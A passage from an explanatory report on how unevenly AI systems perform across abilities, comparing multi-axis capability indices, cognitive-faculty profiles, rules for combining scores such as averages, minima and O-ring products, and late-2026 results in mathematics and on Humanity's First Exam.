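| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI puzzles, visual physics | Probably above average adults, roughly level with skilled generalists, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, hazardous biology and chemistry | Above all nine groups |
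| Agentic capabilities | Long coding tasks, freelance projects | About level with skilled generalists |
| Legacy question answering | Older reading and common-sense tests | Unknown, because the newest models never took them |

The best models beat committees of experts on one axis and lose to single experts on another, a difference that a single number cannot show. The extra axes also improve predictions of scores left out of the fit. Measured by the log probability each version gave to those scores, the four-axis version beat a one-axis version by about 1,000 (standard error 33) and a three-axis version by about 190.

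The science result needs careful interpretation because the tests reward recall across a whole field, and no person can read as widely as a language model. Every model on that axis since 2023 scores higher than all the groups of people, including models that nobody would have called better scientists than a committee of experts.

The bigger difficulty is a shortage of data. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores from which to estimate four abilities. When the researchers ran the program on the scores alone, repeated runs produced different sets of axes. The axes became stable only when they added two assumptions, that each new release in a family of models is probably better than the last, and that experts are at least as good as skilled generalists at everything. The second assumption is doubtful, because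 a chemist may be no better than other graduates at visual puzzles. The two assumptions account for only about a tenth of the improvement over one axis, so the case for several axes doesn't depend on them, though the choice of these four does.

Even then, four of the ten final runs placed the groups of people differently from the other six. The best models are still below average adults in fluid intelligence in those four runs and probably above them in the rest, and both versions fit the scores equally well. Some of the human baselines are also based on very little data. The score for skilled generalists on a hard mathematics test comes from one doctoral student who doesn't especially like mathematics. So there is good evidence that one axis is too few, but much weaker evidence for exactly how far above or below people a model is on each of the four axes.

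### Choosing in advance: ten faculties

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) bases its list of faculties on research on the human mind. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a loose term for AI with the breadth of human ability.) This Google DeepMind framework has eight basic faculties: perception, generation of outputs such as speech and actions, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine the others. Burnell and colleagues expect that a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten will fail at some real tasks that most people can do.

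They propose testing a system on many tasks for each faculty. The questions would be private, so that the system can't have seen them in training, and an independent body would check the results. Some tasks should be easy for people, since AI sometimes gets these wrong. A large sample of people, representative of adults with at least a secondary education, would then do the same tasks under the same conditions, with the same tools. For each faculty, the profile would give the percentage of these people that the system beats.

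A reader needs no statistics to understand that a system beats 97% of adults at reasoning and 20% at social cognition. But percentages stop at 100, so they hide the growth of a peak, much as a limit on z-scores does. Each of the ten scores also combines many task scores, and Burnell and colleagues leave open how to combine them.

The framework is still a plan. The profiles in the paper describe imaginary systems, and Burnell and colleagues say there are large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. They want to test whole systems, including any built-in search engine or calculator, because that is what people will use. But when a system looks up a historical date, we learn that it can search but little about its memory. They also warn that no cognitive profile can replace a trial of the system on the actual job.

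### Grading the questions as well as the systems

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, also fix the abilities in advance, but they have a working method and results for real models. The method, ADeLe (from "annotated demand levels"), has 18 scales. Eleven cover broad abilities, such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a question is and how long it takes, both of which can make the question harder without requiring more skill.

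A written guide for each scale describes what a question demands at each level, from 0 (nothing) to 5 and above. As a rule of thumb, about one person in ten can answer a question at level 2, one in a hundred at level 3, and one in a thousand at level 4. GPT-4o used the guides to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample of questions, its ratings agreed closely with the consensus ratings of five people.

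A system's ability on a scale is the level at which it gets half the questions right. To measure knowledge of natural science, for example, Zhou and colleagues took the questions on which no other demand was higher than the demand for that knowledge, calculated the share of correct answers at each level, and fitted an S-shaped curve. The ability of Llama-3.1-405B, an open model from Meta, was 4.3, and it answered 62% of those questions correctly. Adding hundreds of copies of the level 5 questions would lower this percentage to below 40%, but the ability would still be 4.3. The ability also stays the same when other companies release new models, which isn't true of a factor analysis or the Epoch index.

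Since questions and systems share the same scales, a profile can explain a particular failure. In the paper's example, a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system will probably fail because the question's demand on the second scale is 4 and the system's ability is only 2. Comparing averages would predict success, since the system's average ability of 2.25 is well above the question's average demand of 1.25.

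The scales also help explain why researchers disagree about whether AI can reason. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, which describes the work after its 2026 publication in *Nature*, reports that the same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" benchmark and below 15% on another, because the two demand very different levels of reasoning and often of other abilities too. For instance, a civil service exam presented as a test of logic also requires a good deal of knowledge.

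Zhou and colleagues tested 15 models, up to OpenAI's o1. The larger models knew more. The reasoning models were better at logic and quantities, as expected. They were also better at picking out relevant information and understanding other minds, though only about 300 questions tested the last ability.

The researchers then trained a simple program to predict from the demand levels which questions each model would get right. The table compares it with two other predictors that work from the text of the question. Each score is how often a predictor gives a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. A model's average accuracy, used as a predictor, always scores 0.5 because it gives every question the same chance.

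| Predictor | New questions from familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks | Unfamiliar benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADeLe demand levels | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Language model trained to predict success | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Statistics of the words in the question | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

The advantage is largest on unfamiliar benchmarks, which are the closest of the three to what an official faces. Microsoft describes the method as predicting performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. That figure seems to be a misreading, since it matches the two models' scores for familiar tasks on the scale used in the table (0.88 and 0.87). On unfamiliar benchmarks they score 0.83 and 0.82, and o1 scores only 0.71. Zhou and colleagues attribute the weaker results with reasoning models to a lack of hard questions. o1 got 84% of all the questions right, so the collection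 would need much harder ones to be useful for assessing the systems of late 2026. It also contains only text.

These results are good evidence for looking at what each question demands, but weaker evidence for 18 separate scales. Zhou and colleagues found that six of the scales predict about as well as all 18. The main comparisons also don't include one overall difficulty rating for each question, so it is hard to say how much of the success comes from having several scales and how much from knowing which questions are hard.

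### "Human level" depends on which humans

A profile can mislead if its rows use different human baselines, as they did in the example with the two Gemini models. Even a single test can have more than one baseline. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives an expert score of about 70% for GPQA Diamond, while the four-axis index uses 81%. A model that scored 75% would be above the first expert baseline but below the second.

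ADeLe's rule of thumb doesn't fully solve this, because it assumes that each step up any scale is ten times rarer among people. If each step on the logic scale were only four times rarer, one person in 64 would reach a level three steps up, rather than the one in 1,000 that the rule implies. A system with a 4 for logic and a 4 for natural science would then look even, although it would be very uneven compared with people.

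Romero and colleagues tried to correct the scales so that each level means the same thing for the world's population. They took questions with known human results from school tests and other studies, and asked a language model to estimate how many people worldwide would answer each one correctly, given who had taken the test and how they had done. After this correction, AI systems were further ahead of people in knowledge than in other abilities. This agrees in direction with the four-axis index, but the evidence is indirect because nobody has given these questions to a representative sample of the world's population. The researchers did check that the method could predict a full sample's results from a subgroup's, and the errors were small.

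### People are uneven too

All these methods use human abilities as the standard, which one could object is arbitrary. Morris and colleagues concede that jaggedness is an "inherently anthropocentric concept". A human standard can also leave out abilities that people don't have. For example, Burnell and colleagues mention perception by lidar, which measures distance with laser light, but their ten faculties don't include it.

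The objection is right about the concept, but it does little to justify using a single grade. Officials use their experience of other people to fill in what a grade leaves out, and only a comparison with people can show them where that experience will mislead them.

AI can also be uneven in a way that doesn't depend on comparison with people. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* defines this unevenness as local and hard to see. A system answers one question correctly but fails another that looks almost the same, as with the kiwi problem. Profiles can miss this too, because both questions may fall under the same ability, where a single score hides the difference.

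Individual people are uneven too, which is a more awkward fact for supporters of profiles. Buczylowska and Petermann (2018), in *Intraindividual Variability in Executive Function Performance in Healthy Adults*, gave 444 healthy Germans six tests of planning, judgement and verbal fluency. On average, a person's best and worst results were about two standard deviations apart. When scores were adjusted for age, the gap was more than three standard deviations for 15% of them. *Discrepancies in Wechsler Adult Intelligent Scale III profile*, a study of adults with and without attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, likewise found that even those without the disorder usually have uneven scores on the main parts of an intelligence test.

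*Intraindividual Variability across Neuropsychological Tests* (Halliday, Stawski and colleagues, 2018) used essentially the same measure as the jaggedness index, the standard deviation of one person's standardised scores. The average for 30 healthy people aged 65 or over, across 15 test scores, was 0.79. Almost no actual person would therefore have an index of 0, although the average of a large group would. Most people would also fail a standard that requires a system to beat the median adult on all ten of Burnell and colleagues' faculties. If every pair of faculties correlated at 0.5, only about one person in eleven would meet it.

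Gemini 3 Pro's index of 0.91 looks fairly normal next to 0.79, but an index from two tests tends to be lower than one from fifteen, so it is fairer to compare the model with people who take two tests. The average correlation between tests in the German study was 0.25. If two tests had that correlation and their scores followed a bell curve, about one person in 70 would be as uneven as Gemini 2.5 Pro, and about one in seven would be as uneven as Gemini 3 Pro.

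Officials don't give people a single grade for everything. A surgeon, for example, can't use a medical degree in place of a driving test. People get separate licences because their abilities are uneven, which is an argument for treating AI systems the same way.

How unusual a gap is also depends on how closely the two abilities are linked in people. If scores on the two tests correlated at 0.5, only about one person in 400 would be as uneven as Gemini 2.5 Pro, and one in 15 as uneven as Gemini 3 Pro, though neither model's jaggedness index would change. Proving theorems and counting fruit are linked far more closely than that, since hardly anyone can prove theorems but not count fruit. Even a small gap between them would therefore be very unusual in a person, but it would still count as small on the index.

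## The case for a better grading rule: average, weakest or strongest ability

The British driving test combines many skills into a single pass or fail, but examiners don't average them. A candidate who parks perfectly and then drives through a red light fails. Supporters of the third view accept that AI is uneven and that officials need one grade. They think that grade can work if AI assessors, like driving examiners, combine abilities using a rule that fits the decision.

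Claims that an AI system is "human-level" often come with no grading rule. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that definitions of "human-level" AI don't specify which tests to use, how to combine the results, or what counts as success. Whoever makes the claim can then fill these gaps in whatever way supports it.

### Two systems with the same average

Suppose system U (for uneven) scores 95, 95, 95 and 15 out of 100 on four abilities, and system E (for even) scores 75 on all four.

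| Rule | U | E | Can a strength make up for a weakness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 75 | 75 | Yes, point for point |
| Geometric mean | 60 | 75 | Partly |
| Harmonic mean | 41 | 75 | Only a little |
| Minimum | 15 | 75 | No |
| Maximum | 95 | 75 | Weaknesses don't count at all |

The geometric mean multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root, so equal percentage changes in any score have the same effect. Raising U's weakest score from 15 to 15.8 helps as much as raising one of its 95s to 100. The harmonic mean divides 4 by the sum of 1/score, which gives low scores even more weight.

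All five rules belong to one family, the generalised means:

M = ((1/n) × Σ sᵢ^p)^(1/p)

The sᵢ are the n scores, and p sets how far a strength can make up for a weakness. The formula gives the average when p is 1 and the harmonic mean when p is −1, and it approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0. It approaches the minimum score as p becomes very negative and the maximum as p becomes very large.

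U and E tie on the average partly because of how the tests are scored. Suppose a system instead earned one point each time it halved its error rate, starting from 100%. A score of 75 would become 2, a 95 about 4.3 and a 15 about 0.2, so E would average 2 and U 3.3. Reynolds (2026) makes the general point in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that putting a legal score and a mathematical score on the same scale from zero to one doesn't make equal gains on them equal improvements. The minimum and maximum are less affected, since U's weakest ability is the same one on either scale.

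### Grading by a floor on "most" tasks

The widely cited *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) grades general AI systems by something close to their weakest ability. It sets out five levels of performance above "No AI". An Emerging system matches or somewhat outperforms an unskilled person. A Competent system is at least as good as the median skilled adult, an Expert one reaches the 90th percentile of skilled adults, a Virtuoso one reaches the 99th, and a Superhuman one outperforms everyone. "Skilled" means skilled at the task being tested, so a test of written English compares the system only with people who are fluent in English.

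A general system's level is the one it reaches on most cognitive tasks, even if it does better on some. In September 2023, the researchers judged ChatGPT and its rivals Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right, so they rated these systems Emerging overall.

The researchers chose not to specify what share of tasks counts as "most". They expected it to be very high but probably below 100%, because individual people are uneven too. For an uneven system, that share can decide the grade. If the scores of U and E are percentiles among skilled adults, E is Competent. U is Expert, one level above E, if passing on three of the four abilities is enough, but Emerging, one level below E, if it must pass on all four.

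*Levels of AGI* supports both readings. Testers can assume that a system has reached a level if it passes most of a broad benchmark at that level, but they can also deny it the level by finding several things that people can typically do and the system can't. An uneven system could meet both conditions. *Levels of AGI* defends the first test by arguing that any undiscovered failures would eventually be too specialised or unusual to matter. That would be reasonable for a person, but it assumes that doing well on most tasks means having no important weaknesses elsewhere, and jaggedness puts that inference in doubt for AI.

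Another objection, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) attributes to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, is that the framework has only two degrees of breadth, narrow and general. They propose five levels of generality in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). Grading breadth as well as performance would tell a reader more about U, but U would then have two grades instead of one.

### Ten equal parts

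*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a plain average. It defines AGI as AI with mental abilities at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It divides that standard into ten abilities, adapted from a theory of human intelligence that psychologists developed from a century of test results. Each ability is worth 10 points.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
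|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The total more than doubled even though three of the ten abilities didn't improve. These scores are for old models, but Hendrycks and colleagues' project page still listed no scores for newer models in August 2026.

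The cap of 10 points limits how much a strength can compensate for a weakness, which suits a definition of human-level AI. But like the limit on z-scores, it hides further improvement in a system's strongest abilities. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so any further progress there would not raise its score.

Hendrycks and colleagues also describe how a strength can hide a weakness, which they call a "capability contortion". A model that can't store new memories can still appear to remember a project if its users paste the whole history into each conversation. This workaround relies on working memory, takes a lot of computing, and breaks down on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. A search engine can correct a model's unreliable recall of facts, but it doesn't let the model learn from experience.

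They compare a mind to an engine, which is limited by its weakest parts. This comparison fits a minimum or a geometric mean better than the average they use. They acknowledge that a system could score 90% with no long-term memory, which they liken to amnesia. They say they include the total for convenience and that it could mislead, so they recommend publishing the ten scores with it.

In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects to the equal weights. He argues that a slow system can still learn and reason, but one that retains nothing can't build on its experience, so speed and memory shouldn't count equally. He would give more weight to abilities that are more central to human intelligence or that other abilities depend on. Since nobody knows the right weights, he recommends publishing the equal-weight score with the range that other reasonable weights produce.

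Reynolds's own illustrative weights show the limits of this remedy. He gives 14% to reasoning and 6% to speed, but only 7% to storing long-term memories, which is less than under equal weighting. With these weights, GPT-5's total would rise from 57% to about 64%, although it still couldn't store a memory. Reynolds offers the weights only as a starting point, and different ones would lower the score. But under any weighted average, a system that lacks an ability loses no more than that ability's weight, so assessors need a different kind of rule for essential abilities.

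Reynolds also objects that Hendrycks and colleagues test each ability only once. A model might score 70% for reasoning today and 30% in a new session tomorrow. He proposes separate measures of whether a system's pattern of abilities persists, whether it retains what it learns, and whether it corrects its errors. He combines the three using the geometric mean, so scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.54, compared with 0.67 for the average.

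*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human thinking isn't general in any meaningful way, and that matching a well-educated adult is an unnecessarily narrow goal. Anyone who accepts these claims has little reason to count unevenness against a system or to prefer E to U.

### Averages that penalise unevenness

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, keeps the ten scores but changes the rule for combining them. He considers a strict minimum impractical because the grade changes only when the weakest ability does. Under that rule, GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both get 0. He therefore averages the generalised mean over every value of p from −1 to 1. This would give U about 59 and E 75.

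| Model | Average | Geometric mean | Fourati's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 16% | 24% |

(His average for GPT-5 is one point higher than the total that Hendrycks and colleagues give.)

Under the new measure, improving a system's weakest ability can raise its score much more than it raises the average. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% for storing memories and is otherwise the same. Its average would be 61%, only three points higher than GPT-5's, but its score under his formula would more than double, to about 55%.

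That sensitivity is also a problem, because the score depends heavily on how zeros are handled. Any zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. His published figures match a replacement of 0.0001%. If he had used 1% instead, GPT-5's geometric mean would have been about 39% and its final score about 36%, which is 12 points higher. No test of memory is precise enough to distinguish 0.0001% from 1%.

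Fourati supports the measure by noting that its results resemble scores on hard reasoning tests. Versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, closer to the measure's 24% than to the average of 58%. This is weak support, because the scores depend on how hard the designers made the puzzles, and an easier set would have matched the average.

He is more persuasive about how scores are merged within each of the ten abilities. GPT-5's 70% for reasoning includes full marks for deduction and planning and a zero for adaptation, which means working out an unstated rule from feedback. With a geometric mean, the 70% falls to 19%, or to 5% if all the parts count equally. Even a better rule for combining the ten scores would leave such gaps hidden, because each score is already an average.

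The choice of rule can also change which model comes first. Fourati lists the scores of four models on 17 benchmarks. GPT-5.1 averages 58.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averages 56.5%. With the geometric mean, Claude leads 42.3% to 39.7%, entirely because GPT-5.1 scored only 3.5% on a test of understanding computer screens. A buyer who needs a system to operate office software should care about that low score, but one who needs help with chemistry could ignore it.

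### Why a worst-case grade can be a late warning

In *On Jaggedness* (2026), the researcher Dominic Coey argues that grading a very uneven system by its weakest ability is closer to incautious than cautious, despite how it sounds. By the time the weakest ability reaches human level, the average and strongest abilities will be far above it, so an official who waits for the weakest-ability grade to look impressive will react late.

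To see the size of the delay, suppose people score 75 on each ability, the scale has no upper limit, and U improves by 10 points a year on each ability. U's minimum reaches 75 after six years, when its other three scores are 155. Its maximum was above human level from the start.

The delay shrinks if the weakest ability catches up. If it gained 30 points a year while the others gained 10, the minimum would reach 75 in two years, with the others at 115. This is plausible, because developers have good reason to work on an obvious weakness. But a minimum can fail to reflect much of a system's progress. In the scores from Hendrycks and colleagues, it stayed at 0 from GPT-4 to GPT-5, while mathematics rose from 4 points to 10 and reasoning from 0 to 7.

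Coey thinks the choice of rule also helps explain why people disagree about the pace of AI. People who judge models by their best results see fast progress, because those results keep improving. Someone who judges by the worst results could look at the same scores and see slow progress, because every model so far makes basic mistakes somewhere.

His argument is compatible with using the minimum to decide whether to rely on a system. A hospital that refuses to let U work unsupervised because of its 15 is being cautious. But a low minimum doesn't show that a system is harmless, and it would be a mistake to infer from the same 15 that U can't yet do anything a government would need to prepare for.

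### One success or one failure

The right rule depends on what happens when the system succeeds or fails. Coey says the best case matters more when one success is enough. Someone looking for a mathematical proof or a new material can discard any number of failed attempts, as long as attempts are easy to check. A system that finds a proof on 5% of its attempts has a 99.4% chance of finding at least one in 100 attempts, if the attempts are independent.

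The worst case matters more when one failure can do serious and irreversible harm. Coey's example is a chatbot that contributes to a user's psychosis. If a chatbot goes badly wrong in one of every 10,000 conversations, it will do so about 100 times in a million, and its excellent answers to everyone else don't undo the harm. Some tasks depend on both the best and worst performance. A self-driving car can prevent accidents with better-than-human sensing, but it must also avoid mistakes that no human driver would make.

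The condition that answers be easy to check excludes a lot of ordinary work. In the consulting experiment, graders found even the AI users' wrong recommendations persuasive. When wrong answers are hard to recognise, extra attempts produce more of them to choose from, and the system's best result is a poor guide to what its users will get.

### When the scores multiply

Many jobs fall between these extremes because they need several tasks to go well together. Coey models them with an idea from the economist Michael Kremer, who published it in 1993 and named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Agglomerations' *The Last Ten Per Cent* summarises it as a weak link reducing the value of the whole effort. Output is the product of the scores on the separate tasks:

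output = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

If each q is the chance of completing a task, U finishes a job that needs all four tasks 13% of the time (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.15), and E finishes it 32% of the time (0.75⁴). The geometric mean is the fourth root of this product, so it always ranks systems in the same order as their chance of finishing the job. This is a practical reason to use the geometric mean, which Fourati's comparison with puzzle scores doesn't provide. It is the right rule when one system must do everything and every task is essential.

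The result changes when people can take over some of the tasks. Suppose a person scores 0.8 on each of the four and would finish the whole job 41% of the time. E is worse than the person at everything, so it adds nothing. U can do the three tasks at which it is excellent and leave the fourth to the person, which gives 0.95³ × 0.8, or 69%. U is the worse choice alone and much the better one as part of a team. The best possible output takes the higher score on each task:

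best output = max(q₁ᴴ, q₁ᴬᴵ) × … × max(qₙᴴ, qₙᴬᴵ)

H stands for the person's scores and AI for the system's. In this model, a very uneven system can bring large economic gains long before its weakest ability reaches human level.

The gains depend on whether the job can be divided. Coey calls a job "messy" if its tasks come in bundles that are hard to separate. If U's weak task is tied to one of its strong ones, the person has to do both, and the team's success rate falls to 58%. If all four tasks are inseparable, the person does the whole job and the rate returns to 41%. Someone also has to know which tasks to hand over, which is hard when, as the consultants found, people can't tell beforehand where the AI will fail. Coey suggests that handing over may become easy if AI systems learn to recognise when a person would do better.

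Some evidence supports this part of the model. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) found that the steps AI carries out tend to sit next to each other in a workflow. AI carried out less of a job when the steps suited to AI were scattered through it. AI can therefore affect two jobs with the same share of suitable steps very differently, and the paper warns that this share can be a misleading guide to AI's effect on an occupation.

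*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) draws a similar conclusion about indices that add up how exposed each of a worker's tasks is to AI. It argues that such indices overstate how many workers AI will displace when the quality of one task affects the value of the others. If AI takes over three of a worker's four tasks, the worker has more time for the fourth. If the person working with U used that time to raise their score on the fourth task from 0.8 to 0.9, the team's success rate would rise from 69% to 77%. The worker's remaining task also becomes more valuable, so their pay could rise.

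The simple product can underestimate how well a system would do working alone, because it allows only one attempt at each task. If U could check its results on the fourth task and make ten independent attempts, its chance of success on that task would rise from 15% to 80%, and its chance of finishing the job from 13% to 69%. Employers can also redesign the work. Coey expects them to build new sequences made up only of tasks AI does well, so a system with a low floor could still work with great autonomy on jobs that nobody has today.

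### Different decisions need different rules

U is the better choice for a proof search where proofs are easy to check and for a team where a person does the fourth task, while E is better for working alone on a job that needs all four abilities. No single grade can rank them correctly for all these purposes, and supporters of the third view largely concede this. Fourati writes that no single number, including his own, can fully capture general intelligence. *Levels of AGI* recommends that developers publish the mix of levels a system reaches on different tasks, so that policymakers can see how uneven its abilities are.

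Even the plain average can be the right rule for one organisation and the wrong one for another. If U's fourth ability makes up 10% of an organisation's work, U's average is 87. If it makes up 60%, the average is 47. E averages 75 in both cases, so U scores higher wherever the fourth ability is less than a quarter of the work. Gans (2026) concludes in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* that AI providers should report performance by type of task, so that organisations can apply their own weights.

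Reynolds's 2026 paper includes an invented case in which merging results would mislead even a single user. A law firm tests an AI assistant on 200 requests about termination clauses and 200 about notice periods, with lawyers reviewing every memo. Errors remain in one memo on termination clauses and 18 on notice periods. The firm accepts an error rate of up to 3%. The combined rate is 4.75%, so the firm would reject the assistant altogether, although it does well enough on termination clauses. If nine in ten requests had been about termination clauses, the combined rate would have been about 1.4%, and the firm might have approved the assistant for notice periods too, where 9% of the memos contain errors.

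The firm also forbids any memo from containing a citation whose source can't be found. Two of the memos on notice periods break this rule, and the good memos can't make up for them, however many there are. Reynolds argues that an average may be fine for describing a system but is unacceptable when the decision involves a bottleneck or a line that the system must not cross. The same is true when regulators set a separate danger threshold for each hazard, because a low score for cooking doesn't offset a high one for designing pathogens.

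The third view now applies only to grades for particular decisions. A grade for unsupervised hospital work could use the system's lowest score among the abilities the work requires, and a grade for proof search could use its highest score. Each would be a single number that a reader could act on, but an assessor needs the separate ability scores to calculate them.

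## How uneven AI systems are in late 2026

Anyone grading AI needs recent scores, because many well-known examples of its weaknesses come from models that newer ones have replaced. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which called AI performance jagged, came out months before OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 family, which now lead most benchmarks. Some of the gaps in older models have since closed, others remain, and a few are hard to judge because the latest scores are too old.

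### Strengths and weaknesses within mathematics

In early August 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved ten major problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. One solution was the first example of a non-sofic group, an algebraic structure that finite ones can't closely approximate. Another was about colouring the lines between points. If every pair of points in a large enough set is joined by a line in one of k colours, some three points must form a triangle of a single colour. The AI proved that the number of points needed grows faster than exponentially with k. AI had also found counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in algebra and the unit distance conjecture in geometry. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) also mentions a reported formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language that lets a computer check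 every step of a proof.

In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) calls the August results extraordinarily impressive, but doesn't think the models are better than everyone at every part of mathematics. If they were, they would be producing far more results, because they work so much faster than people. This evidence is indirect, since the number of results also depends on how much computing time companies spend on mathematics and which problems they choose.

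Gowers also noticed that almost all the famous problems AI had solved by then involved finding a counterexample, an object that breaks a supposed rule, rather than proving that a rule always holds. The colouring result fits this pattern because its proof constructs large colourings with no single-coloured triangle.

What counts as a counterexample is less obvious than it sounds. Ivan Vinogradov proved in 1937 that every odd number beyond some point is the sum of three primes. One could say that he found a counterexample to the claim that no such point exists. Gowers rejects that description because all the difficulty lay in proving something about every large odd number, and the point itself was an afterthought. So the theory that AI is especially good at counterexamples has to be about where the difficulty of a problem lies, not just how the problem is worded.

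The pattern rests on only a few results, and it may partly reflect what people had already tried. Mathematicians who believe a conjecture mostly try to prove it, which could leave counterexamples for a machine to find. The reported Riemann result doesn't fit the pattern. Gowers expected that his post would soon be of interest mainly as a record of how things stood in early August.

In June, the First Proof project tested older models on ten research problems from many areas of mathematics and paid experts to grade the answers. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, reports that ChatGPT-5.5 Pro solved four or five of them. A system from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, which used the same ChatGPT model but could consult Claude and Gemini when it got stuck, solved six or seven. The counts are uncertain because the graders accepted proofs with minor flaws, and some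 flaws were borderline. The systems were good at finding obscure references and repeatedly trying known techniques. In one case, an AI completed an approach that the people who set the problem had thought of but found too tedious. The systems also produced a great deal of nonsense, which people had to sort through.

Models also differ in which fields they are best at. September's GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index and 164 on its software engineering index, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). On the same scale, GPT-5 scores 150 overall and Astra scores 166, so the gap between Astra's two fields is noticeable but not dramatic, at more than a third of the progress from GPT-5 to Astra.

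The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, seems to have kept the weakness. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. The researchers chose fields where they expect the best models to be most valuable and deliberately left out government work, so an official can't assume that the overall ranking applies to work in a ministry.

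### Humanity's First Exam

Humanity's First Exam, which Google DeepMind published on 24 November 2026, tests whether models can answer easy questions correctly every time. Its name refers to Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs, and the model must count those at the front that have no steam rising from them. Another shows a neon sign, and the model must give the colour of the third letter of each word.

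Kelly and colleagues began with social media posts that mocked elementary mistakes by new models. They used these and other lists of failures to put together 500 trial questions, sorted them into 23 skills, and then wrote new questions for each skill. The final exam covers 20 of the skills and has 544 prompts in 136 families of four, each made up of an original question and three variations. The variations change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

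The researchers tested 18 models, none of which could search the web or run code. A model's single-try score is the share of its answers that are correct. The stricter score counts a family only if the model answers each of the family's four prompts correctly on all four attempts, for a total of 16 correct answers.

The five best models scored between 96% and 98% on a single try, and given several attempts, they could solve every family. On a stricter score, which counts only the families a model got right on all 16 tries, they averaged 85.8% (85.6% according to the trade site GCN) and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% on the strict score. Faisal reports strict scores of 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon, 73.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 18.6% for the weakest model. Even the weakest model could solve nearly all the families given several attempts,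 so its main weakness was inconsistency.

The two scores together also show that Astra's errors must be concentrated in a small number of families that it gets wrong repeatedly. If its errors were random, 97.8% accuracy would give 16 correct answers in a row for about 70% of families (0.978¹⁶), but Astra managed 92.4%. Errors are also concentrated for the top five as a group, since 97% accuracy with random errors would give a strict score of about 61%.

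If a model's mistakes were random, someone would have to check every answer. If they are concentrated in certain kinds of question, an organisation can avoid using the model for those, provided it can recognise them beforehand, which the consultants in the 2023 experiment couldn't do.

### Why the exam can't say how often AI fails at easy tasks

The researchers gave each original question four times to each of five models from the first half of 2026, and kept it only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. They also wanted failures with "shock value", meaning mistakes that would look absurd from a model with such advanced abilities.

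An exam made up entirely of easy questions that can trip up models is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but its scores are a poor guide to everyday use. Suppose one easy question in 20 is tricky in this way, and models always answer the other 19 correctly. A model that gets 3% of the exam questions wrong would then get only 0.15% of easy questions in general wrong. The true share of tricky questions could be much higher or lower than one in 20, and the exam scores can't be used to estimate it.

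The filter also lets through some questions that models rarely get wrong. If every model answered a question wrongly once in 100 attempts, that question would have an 18% chance of getting at least one wrong answer in 20, and so of passing this stage. The filter may also have slightly favoured OpenAI. Of the five models used to select questions, two came from Google, two from Anthropic and only one from OpenAI. Questions that only Google's or Anthropic's models find hard therefore had more chances to be selected, and newer models from those companies may have inherited the same weaknesses. It is unclear whether this affected the ranking, but a small lead for Astra should be given little weight.

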